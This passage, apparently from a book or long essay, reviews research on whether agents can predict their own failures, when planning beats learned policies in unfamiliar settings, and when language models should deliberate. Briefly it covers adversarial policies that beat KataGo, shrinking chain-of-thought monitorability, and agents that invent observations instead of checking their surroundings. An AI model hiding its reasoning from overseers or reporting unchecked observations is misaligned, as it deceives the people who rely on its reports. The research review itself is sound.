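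Confidence usually fell during the work, and by similar amounts in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average forecast of success was 17 percent, fairly close to its actual success rate of 27 percent. But its AUROC was only 52 percent, where 50 percent is chance, so its individual forecasts were almost useless for telling which attempts would succeed.

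Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the forecasts by about the same amount for good and bad code. A simple statistical correction of the original forecasts produced much better calibration. The experiment also shows that using disagreement between models as a warning can miss errors they share. In 87 percent of tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were correct.

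Newer, stronger models also appear to be overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), several models forecast their success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. All were too optimistic, by 13 to 38 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 to 41 on a harder one. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B was the most. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

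### Training for accuracy and training for self-knowledge

Better training can make an agent succeed more often without helping it recognise its remaining failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to do the second. The model stated a confidence c at every step of a task, and its reward included the term

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this term is highest when c equals the true probability of success. For an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time, the average reward is 0.79 if it reports 70 percent and about 0.71 if it reports 99 percent.

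In live training on simulated household tasks, rewards of this kind reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to less than 12, without lowering the success rate. The agent mainly learned which tasks it was likely to fail, and was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

In a separate experiment with recorded online-shopping tasks, training the model only to reproduce the recorded actions raised the AUROC of its confidence from 50 to 56 percent. Adding the confidence reward raised it to 86 percent. Part of the difference between the two trained models comes from formatting, because the model without the confidence reward gave a readable confidence value in only 56 percent of its answers, and Hathidara counted each missing value as 50 percent.

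Much of the improvement could also reflect how long an attempt had already taken, since long attempts often fail. On two of three sets of recorded tasks, a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence. After Hathidara removed the effect of these two cues, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 63 to 81 percent, while the untrained model's AUROC was close to chance.

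Training also made the model's output probabilities misleading. Before training, they predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. Afterwards, on two of the three sets of tasks, the model tended to assign higher probabilities to its words in failed attempts than in successful ones. An engineer who relies on output probabilities should therefore check that they still predict success after every round of training.

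The robot experiments don't settle whether better demonstrations help a policy recognize when it is beyond its competence, because they vary the detector's data but not the quality of the policy's demonstrations. Better policies also give a detector fewer failures to learn from. Ahmed and colleagues had to move and rotate objects to make π0.5 fail often enough in simulation, and *SAFE* leaves out a task in which the policy succeeded 98 percent of the time.

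Alarms are also harder to trust when failures are rare. If only 1 percent of runs fail, a detector that catches 99 percent of failures and has a 3 percent false alarm rate will produce about ten correct alarms and 30 false ones in 1,000 runs. The person who answers them may start to dismiss them all, including the robot's warning before a spill.

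## Do planning agents cope better with new situations?

In the blocked corridor, the planner took the detour as soon as someone corrected its map, while the policy kept pushing against the new wall. But that planner had a correct map and a problem small enough to search completely, and few real planners have both. In experiments under unfamiliar conditions, the effect of planning ranges from a very large benefit to worse performance.

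### Chess with shuffled pieces

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a chess policy on ordinary games and then tested it on altered versions of chess. The policy is a 270-million-parameter transformer trained to imitate Stockfish's best moves in the ChessBench dataset. It takes only the current board as input and does no search.

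It played in three tournaments of six players each. The first used standard chess, and the second used Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings nearly useless. The third used Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The other five players were Stockfish at levels 0 to 4 out of 20, weak settings that add noise to its search. Each pair played 100 games.

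| Player | Elo in standard chess | Elo in Chess960 | Elo in Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 | 384 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 | 239 |
| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 | 10 |
| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 | −61 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 | −223 |
| Cloned policy | 88 (third) | −110 (fifth) | −350 (sixth) |
| Share of the policy's moves that were legal | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |

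The ratings average zero within each tournament, so only the gaps within a column mean anything. In standard chess, the policy is 115 points ahead of Stockfish level 2. In Chess960, it is 124 points behind. The formula for expected scores gives

standard chess: 1 / (1 + 10^(−115/400)) ≈ 0.66

Chess960: 1 / (1 + 10^(124/400)) ≈ 0.33

Shuffling the pieces therefore halved the policy's expected score against the same opponent. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, far too small to explain a change of 239. The gap between the strongest and weakest Stockfish grew only from 458 points to 467, so the engines kept their relative strengths. The policy did much worse even though it never had to handle the shuffled opening itself, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games.

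The model had learned how the pieces move better than it had learned which moves are good. Mészáros and colleagues asked for its first move in the 959 shuffled starting positions. In 72 percent of them, it pushed the queen's pawn or the pawn beside it two squares, both standard openings in ordinary chess. Stockfish chose one of those two moves in only 28 percent.

A more extreme test gave White up to four rooks and 15 knights. About 90 percent of the policy's moves were still legal, but only 2 percent matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56 percent in ordinary positions. With so many pieces, White may have several other winning moves, so the 2 percent probably understates how well the policy played. Milder changes did little harm. The policy solved 58.8 percent of ordinary puzzles and 54.7 percent of puzzles with piece combinations that never appeared in its training, such as three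 white queens.

### How much of the difference comes from planning?

On the website Lichess, the same policy seemed to do as well in Chess960, where it was rated 1571, as in standard chess, where it was rated 1550. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces weakens them too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. This is plausible, but the ratings are poor evidence for it. The policy's opponents had an average rating of 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960, and the share of them who were human rose from 14 to 57 percent. Lichess also rates the two games separately. A rating of 1550 is higher than those of 48.5 percent of players in fast standard chess, while 1571 is higher than those of 42.9 percent in Chess960.

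A different problem with the tournaments is that Stockfish had the correct rules from the start. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to work out from camera images what its actions will do, and it may get this wrong.

Stockfish is also limited to the goal it was programmed with. It plays for checkmate, so it cannot play Horde, where White has no king and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The researchers had to replace it with Fairy-Stockfish, which has Horde's rules and goals built in. The policy was given no information about the new goal, but it still won 76 of its 500 Horde games, 45 of them as Black, because capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess too. The Horde result therefore compares an unadapted policy with a planner that people had adapted to the game.

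Stockfish and the policy also differ in many ways besides search. A cleaner experiment would compare one trained network with and without search.

### The same network with and without search

Aichmüller and colleagues ran this comparison with networks they had trained on searches through planning puzzles. In each puzzle, the same network either picked the action it rated highest or guided a best-first search that always used the exact rules.

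| Test problems | Solved without search | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, new puzzles of the same size | 68% | 100% |
| PushWorld, new puzzles like those in training | 47% | 100% |
| PushWorld, hand-designed puzzles with larger and more varied shapes | 8% | 76% |
| Blocksworld, up to 488 blocks | 100% | 79% |
| Transport, up to 453 objects | 73% | 57% |
| Spanner, up to 833 objects | 100% | 27% |

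PushWorld resembles Sokoban but has objects of many shapes. Its hand-designed puzzles are the best test here of how an agent handles a new situation. The network solved 5 of the 63 puzzles alone and 48 with search. Its ratings were too unreliable to follow on their own but good enough to guide the search.

On the very large problems, search made results worse because it was limited to 10,000 steps or an hour, and some problems offer a huge number of actions at every point. In the hardest problem of another puzzle family, the agent starts with more than 46 million possible actions.

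The other reason is that best-first search requires the network to compare actions from many different situations, while an agent that acts directly only has to rank the actions available now. Suppose the network ranks the actions correctly in every situation but overrates everything on one side of the search tree. Acting directly still works, because each choice involves only one situation, but the search keeps returning to the overrated side and runs out of time. Aichmüller and colleagues found that on larger problems, the network's comparisons between situations deteriorated faster than its ranking of actions within one.

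Developers can also extend a policy's range without adding search. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained policies to imitate an optimal planner on small problems, then tested them on increasingly large ones. Success fell as the problems grew. Training produces many versions of a policy, and developers usually choose one by its results on a fixed set of problems. The researchers instead kept generating larger problems for as long as a version could solve enough of them. The version they chose this way solved Transport problems with up to 67 objects, compared with 23 and 37 for the versions chosen by the two usual methods. The gain in Blocksworld was smaller, from 56 objects with the better of the usual methods to 59.

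### Planning with a learned world model

All these planners had exact rules, whereas MuZero learns its own world model and runs Monte Carlo tree search inside it. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied what MuZero's search contributes and whether it helps in new surroundings.

MuZero can search during training, to choose moves and to give its policy better targets, and again when it is in use. The researchers switched these uses on and off across eight tasks, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100. A version that looked only one step ahead during training had a median score of 46.7. Full search during training raised this to 90.3, even though the finished agent acted without search. Searching in use added the remaining 9.7 points. It helped little in most tasks but was crucial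 in the board game Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum.

Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man, then tested them on unfamiliar mazes. Search with the learned world model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply as prediction errors accumulated.

The researchers then replaced the learned model with the game's own simulator, which makes no prediction errors. Planning with the simulator helped more than planning with the learned model, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes. At 3,125 simulations, performance fell even with the simulator.

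This happens because the search relies on a value network to judge the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges positions in an unfamiliar maze, the agent can choose badly even when it predicts the result of every move perfectly. In a Sokoban experiment, performance collapsed when the agent searched all moves equally instead of following its policy's suggestions, even though the simulator was exact. The value network had learned little about the results of moves that the policy avoids.

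Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning may not help much in new situations. Search will suffer from the agent's mistakes if its judgement doesn't carry over, and the agent may not need to search if it does. The PushWorld results show that a case in between is possible, since the network there was a poor policy but still useful for guiding search.

MuZero's world model learns to predict only rewards, values and moves, so it may leave out details that matter in a new maze. The researchers also trained a version that had to reconstruct what the agent sees. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern was the same. Each agent they studied learned a single task, mostly with everything visible, so agents with broader training may do better. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, a 2021 study of such broader training, calls MuZero a strong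 baseline "with clear room for improvement".

### Blind spots in Go

Even a deep search can fail to correct a Go program's mistaken judgement in time. KataGo, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that opponents trained specifically against it could beat it without playing well. They got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, a trap that amateurs can easily learn to avoid. KataGo had the exact rules and examined thousands of positions per move, but its network misjudged the danger to the ring, and the search relied on that judgement until it was too late.

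*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. In the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. More search made the attacks less successful, but one attacker still won 56 percent of games against a repaired KataGo that ran 65,536 simulations per move.

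These opponents trained for a long time to find positions that KataGo misjudges, whereas an agent working in a kitchen faces no such opponent. The results are therefore little help in estimating how often a planner will fail in ordinary use. But they are strong evidence that exact rules and extensive search do not guarantee sensible behaviour in a strange position.

### Rare scenes on the road

Strange situations arise in road traffic even when no opponent is trying to create them. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a set of 80 simulated scenes made by altering recorded traffic. The scenes include crashed cars, roadworks, people stepping into the road and lane changes in heavy traffic. A car that causes a collision or gets stuck scores zero for that scene.

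| Driving system | How it chooses a path | Ordinary scenes | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Generates paths and scores them with hand-written rules | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Follows the lane and keeps its distance | 77 | 31 |
| DTPP | Generates paths and scores them with a learned function | 73 | 25 |
| GC-PGP | Network outputs the path | 55 | 10 |
| Urban Driver | Network outputs the path | 50 | 4 |

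The explicit planner did best, and the networks that output a path directly did worst. All five learned systems scored between 4 and 25. They were trained only on ordinary traffic, and Hallgarten and colleagues think the lowest-scoring ones are sensitive to even small changes in conditions. But IDM, which compares no alternatives, also beat every learned system, so planning can't be the whole explanation.

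PDM-Closed's score of 42 overstates how well it drove. In the scenes that required a lane change, it scored 62 without ever reaching the target lane, because it drove smoothly and hit nothing. It could not change lanes because every path it considered followed a route fixed at the start. It also did worse than IDM when pedestrians stepped out, partly because it looked only two seconds ahead. In two of those scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within those two seconds.

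A planner can only choose among the options it generates. Hallgarten and colleagues tried to give PDM-Closed more options by having a language model choose a manoeuvre every second, such as overtaking or merging left. PDM-Closed then turned that manoeuvre into a path. The score rose to 53 with a small Llama model but fell to 40 with GPT-3.5, and both language models are now long out of date.

In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) repaired the planner more directly. Their version replans its route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes and relaxes some traffic rules when the road is blocked. It significantly outperformed PDM-Closed and set a new best result for rule-based planners on interPlan. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many of the supposedly hard scenes required little more than the ability to change lanes. Much of PDM-Closed's failure in new situations was therefore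 due to a gap in its program, which engineers could fill without new demonstrations once they had found it.

The same paper also presents a language model that produces a path in a single pass, about 20 times a second, and scored higher on interPlan than any earlier learned system. The researchers expect rules to remain better at reliable manoeuvring and language models to help in ambiguous situations, such as when it is unclear who has right of way. Their combined system adds the language model's path to the candidates that the rule-based planner scores.

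### Robots that plan with world models

Most robot planners have to learn their world models. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), the robot uses a learned model to choose among several action chunks from its policy.

This method depends heavily on the policy's proposals. Suppose each proposal has a 30 percent chance of being good. With eight independent proposals, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent. If an unfamiliar scene cuts each proposal's chance to 1 percent, the chance that at least one is good falls to 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent. Even with a perfect world model, the agent would then have no good proposal to choose 92 percent of the time.

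*PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) lets the planner move away from the policy's proposals. A video model first generates a video of the task from a written instruction, and six of its frames become intermediate goals. The planner then searches for movements much as V-JEPA 2-AC does, but starts from the policy's proposals and aims for the next of these frames. The researchers compared this with acting directly on the same tasks.

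| Method | Real robot arm, four tasks | LIBERO-10, ten simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone (π0) | 13.8% | 38% |
| Planning straight to the final image | 0% | 0% |
| Planning through imagined frames | 55.0% | 22% |
| Planning through imagined frames, starting from the policy's proposals | 68.8% | 60% |

Planning straight to the goal never worked because the planner looked only two movements ahead. Reaching for a cup at first makes the scene look less like the final picture, so the planner avoided that necessary first step. The imagined frames solved this by giving the planner closer goals. When frames from an expert's run replaced the imagined ones, success on LIBERO-10 rose to 88 percent, which means many of the remaining failures came from poor intermediate goals.

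In a simulated pushing task, a weak policy also made the planner's search more efficient, even though it succeeded only 3.3 percent of the time by itself.

The comparison on the real arm favours the planner, however, because the policy learned each task from only ten demonstrations, while the world model also learned from about five hours of an operator moving objects around aimlessly. World models can learn what actions do from aimless play, which gives a cloned policy nothing worth copying, so this is partly a real advantage. But a policy with five more hours of good demonstrations might have done much better than 13.8 percent. The tests also used the tasks from training, so they mostly measure how well each method learns from little data. Planning was also slow. On one task, the full system needed about ten seconds of planning to reach its best success rate.

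Other robot studies from 2026 found much smaller benefits. *Motus2* (2026) used a world model in two ways on two tasks that need a dexterous hand. Planning, by choosing among predicted outcomes while the robot worked, raised success from 65 to 67.5 percent. Using the world model beforehand to improve the policy raised it to 72.5 percent, and doing both raised it to 75 percent. With 40 trials per version, the gain from improving the policy is only three extra successes, and the gain from planning is only one, which is too few to show that planning helped.

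*WB-RSI* (2026) tested a humanoid robot that had to move boxes past barriers and under low obstacles while being shoved from the side. In one version, a language model made every decision about how to handle the box. In the other, a small world model compared possible movements, and the robot consulted the language model only when the predictions fell outside the range the system could rely on. The robot completed 18 of 20 layouts with the world model and 17 without it. The clearer benefit was that planning cut the amount of text the language model had to process and produce by 54.4 percent.

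### Learning to predict without planning

Hamrick's agents gained most from search during training, and a robot policy may likewise benefit from learning to predict even if it never plans. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, tested this with a method they call Just Action Models. The policy trains on demonstrations as usual, but part of its network must also predict what the camera will show a moment later. The training penalty is

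penalty = error in the action + λ (1 − cos(predicted features, recorded features))

Here the features are arrays of numbers that summarise the later image, the cosine is 1 when the two arrays point in the same direction, and λ sets how much the prediction counts. After training, the researchers remove the part that makes the predictions, so in use the robot acts on the current image without predicting what comes next and needs no extra computation.

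They tested the method on 1,506 of the altered LIBERO-Plus tasks, with two existing policy designs:

| What the policy learned to predict | FastWAM design | ImageWAM design |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 45.6% | 61.4% |
| Actions and features of the current image | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| Actions and features of later images | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Actions and features of later images, with the best type of feature for each design | 64.5% | 80.0% |

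The second row is a control, because any extra training task might improve a network's vision. In the ImageWAM design, describing the current image accounts for about 8 of the 19 points gained, and looking ahead accounts for about 10. In the FastWAM design, describing the current image didn't help. Predicting later images added 10 points, and using a different type of feature added 9 more. The researchers compared the types of feature on LIBERO-Plus itself, so the best figures may be slightly optimistic.

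The policies made gains of this size without planning during use, which weakens the argument that an agent must compare possible futures to cope with change. A policy can learn to notice what is about to happen and act on it directly. But Yu and colleagues did not add a planner to the same policies, so their results don't show whether comparing futures would have helped further. All the tests were in simulation, and a stronger policy, built on a recent network for images and text, improved less, from 77.0 to 81.1 percent. Some changes remained almost as damaging as before. The best version of the FastWAM design succeeded in only 25.4 percent of tasks when the camera was moved.

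## When should an agent stop and deliberate?

Search helped one network solve unfamiliar PushWorld puzzles but made another do worse on very large problems, so neither always planning nor never planning suits every task. An agent could act on its learned intuition by default and plan only when planning is likely to help, but it would have to recognise those cases.

### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out in 1991 how an ideal agent would decide. They treated thinking as an action with a benefit and a cost. In their theory, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus the cost of computing:

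value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − value of the best action now − cost

The agent should think for as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act.

Suppose a robot arm can lift an odd-shaped cup by its rim or by its handle. The rim grip works 70 percent of the time. The handle grip's success rate is equally likely to be 40 or 80 percent, so the arm estimates it at 60 percent. Ten seconds of simulation would reveal the true rate. Success scores 1 point, and each second of delay subtracts 0.002 points.

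Acting now: 0.70

Acting after the simulation: ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.75

Value of computation: 0.75 − 0.70 − 10 × 0.002 = 0.03

The simulation is worth running. But if the cup is sliding off the table and each second of delay subtracts 0.01, the value of running the simulation falls to −0.05, so the arm should grab the rim at once.

An agent should stop to think only if thinking might change its action, so uncertainty alone is not a sufficient reason. If the handle grip's true rate could only be 55 or 65 percent, the arm would choose the rim either way, and the ten seconds spent on simulation would be wasted.

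Real agents can rarely calculate this value exactly, because one computation may be useful only for the further computations it leads to. A common shortcut, which *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes, values each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This can miss computations that are useful only in combination. Suppose the handle grip works if and only if the handle is dry and firmly attached, and each condition has an independent 50 percent chance of holding. One good result raises the grip's chance of success from 25 to 50 percent, still below the rim's 70 percent, so neither check seems worth making. Making both checks and then choosing the better grip raises the expected success rate from 70 to 77.5 percent.

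Even the shortcut takes time, and an agent that acts many times a second can't run it before every movement. It has to guess from how the situation looks whether thinking would help, and that guess is a learned intuition too. A rough guess can still be useful. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that the optimal solution is intractable but that some reasoning about when to reason can beat both extremes. Strong chess players evidently guess fairly well, since they think longer in positions where a deeper search helps more. But an agent can learn to do this only if its training includes both situations where thinking helped and ones where it didn't, with feedback that distinguishes them.

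### Language models that answer at once

Language models provide the most direct evidence on when deliberation helps, because the same model can often run with different amounts of written reasoning. Developers now offer this as a setting. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, each with about five or six effort levels (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*).

Models can do a fair amount without writing anything down. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 percent of fairly easy competition mathematics problems right when it had to answer immediately. Adding meaningless filler before the answer, such as a string of counting numbers, raised this to 51 percent, a difference far too large to be chance. The filler contained no hints, so it probably helped by letting the network do more computation before answering,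 much as the Sokoban agent benefited from standing still.

Models' ability to reason without written steps is likely to grow. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that this ability improves when initial training makes models better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model also makes it reveal less of its "thinking". A model may therefore still be deliberating when its written reasoning is switched off.

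### Planning problems with disguised names

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) made the familiar block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld look unfamiliar by renaming "pickup" as "attack" and "unstack" as "feast" without changing the rules. Such changes don't affect a conventional planner. GPT-4 solved only 4.3 percent of 600 problems renamed this way, according to *PlanBench* (2022), which took this as a sign that GPT-4's successes with the ordinary names came from pattern matching.

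Extra training on the ordinary version did not prevent this failure. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a language model trained to produce plans solved none of the disguised problems. It tended to ignore the new description and produce the usual Blocksworld actions.

Recent models are far better at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and made a second version of each with the names replaced by random strings. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

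| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 is the only model in the table that doesn't reason at length before answering. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains its improvement. But the two models differ in other ways, so the table can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

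Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning when the names were disguised, as expected of an agent that deliberates more when recognition fails. But its reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain anyway, for example identifying Sokoban from the pattern of boxes and pushes. It did this in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. In each group of four domains, it solved seven fewer disguised problems than ordinary ones, so recognising old puzzles can't explain most of its success.

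For all this reasoning, the language models need clusters of graphics processors and far more energy than the conventional planners, which typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core. If the rules are already written in a form a planner can use, running the planner is usually the better choice.

### When more reasoning does harm

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often a language model planned while playing Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, either gave only its next action or wrote a plan first. Each version played 100 games.

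| When the model planned | Average reward | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used about 70 times as many tokens as never planning, for almost no gain. In a second task, finding a route through a partly hidden network, the model that planned at every step was the most likely to return to where it had just been. Paglieri and colleagues think constant replanning made it keep abandoning its plans. The best planning frequency also depended on the model. A smaller Llama model did much worse in Crafter the more it planned, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network task with little or no planning, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need a plan.

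An agent can also reason about its environment instead of checking it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) describes reasoning models that relied on their own predictions of what would happen instead of feedback from the environment. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) found similarly that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 often wrote out a series of future actions and made up the observations that would follow. A robot that did this might report that a cup is on the shelf without checking its camera. Both papers tested models that are now old, and newer ones are much better at learning from what happens.

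Some calculations are better left to other software. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on tasks that require tracking a changing state. On one test, models that reasoned in writing were right 17 to 42 percent of the time, while models with tools were right 76 to 94 percent of the time. Without tools, accuracy fell below half after between 19 and 31 steps. Yiu attributes this drop to the design of the networks, but it can't reflect a general limit on plan length, because several of the valid plans that Corrêa and colleagues collected had more than 200 steps.

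Nobody has a reliable rule for predicting where reasoning will help. In November 2026, the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* described this as still unclear.

### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether an agent can cope with rules and goals it hasn't been told. *Schema* (2026) describes games played on a 64 × 64 grid, in which the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same rules into harder puzzles. There are 25 public games and 110 that the organisers keep back for testing.

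The score compares the agent with people playing for the first time. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent earns (h/a)² for that level, up to 1.15. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. An agent that completes two of three levels, the first in as many actions as a person and the second in twice as many, therefore scores

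(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3) = 25%

A further rule limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 50 percent.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games at its highest reasoning effort. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1 percent for the same model inside software that gave it a memory and let it write programs to simulate the games, though the two tests had different budgets. The model saved such programs in 22 of the 25 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that simpler changes also helped: letting the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories.

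ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, lets us separate how much a model reasons from how much of that reasoning it remembers. The model carried forward only the notes it selected when it ran on the standard software, but it also kept its earlier reasoning when it ran on the version ARC Prize calls a provider adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Cost | Score with earlier reasoning kept | Cost |
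|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

When the model had only its notes, more reasoning raised its score by 24 points and almost halved the total cost, because it solved the games in fewer actions. Extra effort made little difference when the model kept its earlier reasoning, but those scores were already close to 100 percent. Medium effort with the earlier reasoning beat maximum effort without it by more than 35 points. An agent that forgets its conclusions has to work them out again and may get them wrong.

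Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so small differences in cost may not mean much. The headline is too dismissive, since people also keep their conclusions from one move to the next. But anyone who relies on such an agent should test it with the software it will run in.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with its earlier reasoning and 70.3 percent without it. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard software with 81.2 percent. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without one. These are strong results for explicit planning in new situations. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into logical rules, planned with them, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent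 of levels.

However, the games suit deliberation unusually well because they wait while the agent thinks, and the score counts actions but not time. Under Russell and Wefald's framework, this means computation carries no penalty. A perfect score also doesn't make a model dependable elsewhere. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users still find faults in the model.

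### Training an agent to choose

Telling a model to plan only when necessary doesn't work well. When Paglieri and colleagues tried it with Llama, the model usually planned all the time or not at all. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose when to plan.

In one design, the model can begin its output with a marker that opens a plan, or go straight to an action. A plan stays in the model's context until the model replaces it. The model itself learns when to produce the marker, without a separate network to decide. Planning is worthwhile when the expected gain in future reward outweighs the tokens used, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. The model never calculates this trade-off. Instead, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to plan in situations where planning has led to more reward.

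The model first learned from 1,024 recorded games played by the larger Llama, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. A control version learned from the same games with the plans removed. Both then trained on Crafter with reinforcement learning, as did two versions that had not seen the recordings.

| Training | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Recorded games, then practice | 0.298 | 0.387 |

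The model given examples of planning beat the much larger untrained Llama's best score of 0.379 while using 85 percent fewer tokens. Without the examples, the model did worse when it was free to plan. Trial and error alone did not teach it when to plan, at least with the amount of practice it had.

Another language model judged that even the best version completed 20 percent of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41 percent for good reasons, such as the arrival of a monster. It neither finished the remaining 39 percent within 15 steps nor had a good reason to drop them.

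Penalising length is another way to discourage needless reasoning. Paglieri and colleagues subtracted 0.001 or 0.005 from the reward for every token of planning. The model wrote fewer and shorter plans, and its score hardly changed. They suggest that it had absorbed the planning into its policy, as a chess network absorbs the results of search. If so, the penalty is safe in Crafter but may be risky elsewhere, because the model could stop planning in situations that its training never included. Some of the team's early attempts to penalise frequent planning made the model stop planning altogether.

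Designers can also set an uncertainty threshold, so that the agent deliberates whenever its estimated risk of error is high enough. Let p be the chance that its first idea is wrong, f the share of wrong ideas that deliberation corrects, b the share of right ideas that it spoils, and c its cost, where a mistake costs 1. Deliberation pays when

p f − (1 − p) b > c, or p > (b + c) / (f + b)

With f at 50 percent, b at 5 percent and c at 0.02, the agent should deliberate when the risk of error is above about 13 percent. Even if c were zero, the threshold would be 9 percent. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time and reconsiders every decision would see its error rate rise from 5 to about 7 percent, because it would introduce more errors than it corrected.

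### When the policy is confidently wrong

All of these methods depend on the agent's own judgment of when it needs help, which is likely to fail where the policy is confidently wrong. Suppose the true risk of error is 40 percent but the agent estimates 5 percent. With the numbers above, deliberating would be worth 0.15 on average, but the agent acts at once. The learned switch has the same weakness, because the same model, with the same training, chooses both the action and whether to plan. If someone moves the cup from its usual place, a policy that has learned to reach left will do so without deliberating.

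A separate monitor can decide when the agent should plan, triggering planning when it detects unfamiliar inputs or signs of failure, however confident the policy is. Roboticists' detectors often miss failures when the surroundings change, and a monitor trained on the same data as the policy may fail on the same inputs. But a false alarm matters much less if it only makes the robot pause and plan than if it calls a person, so the threshold for triggering planning can be lower.

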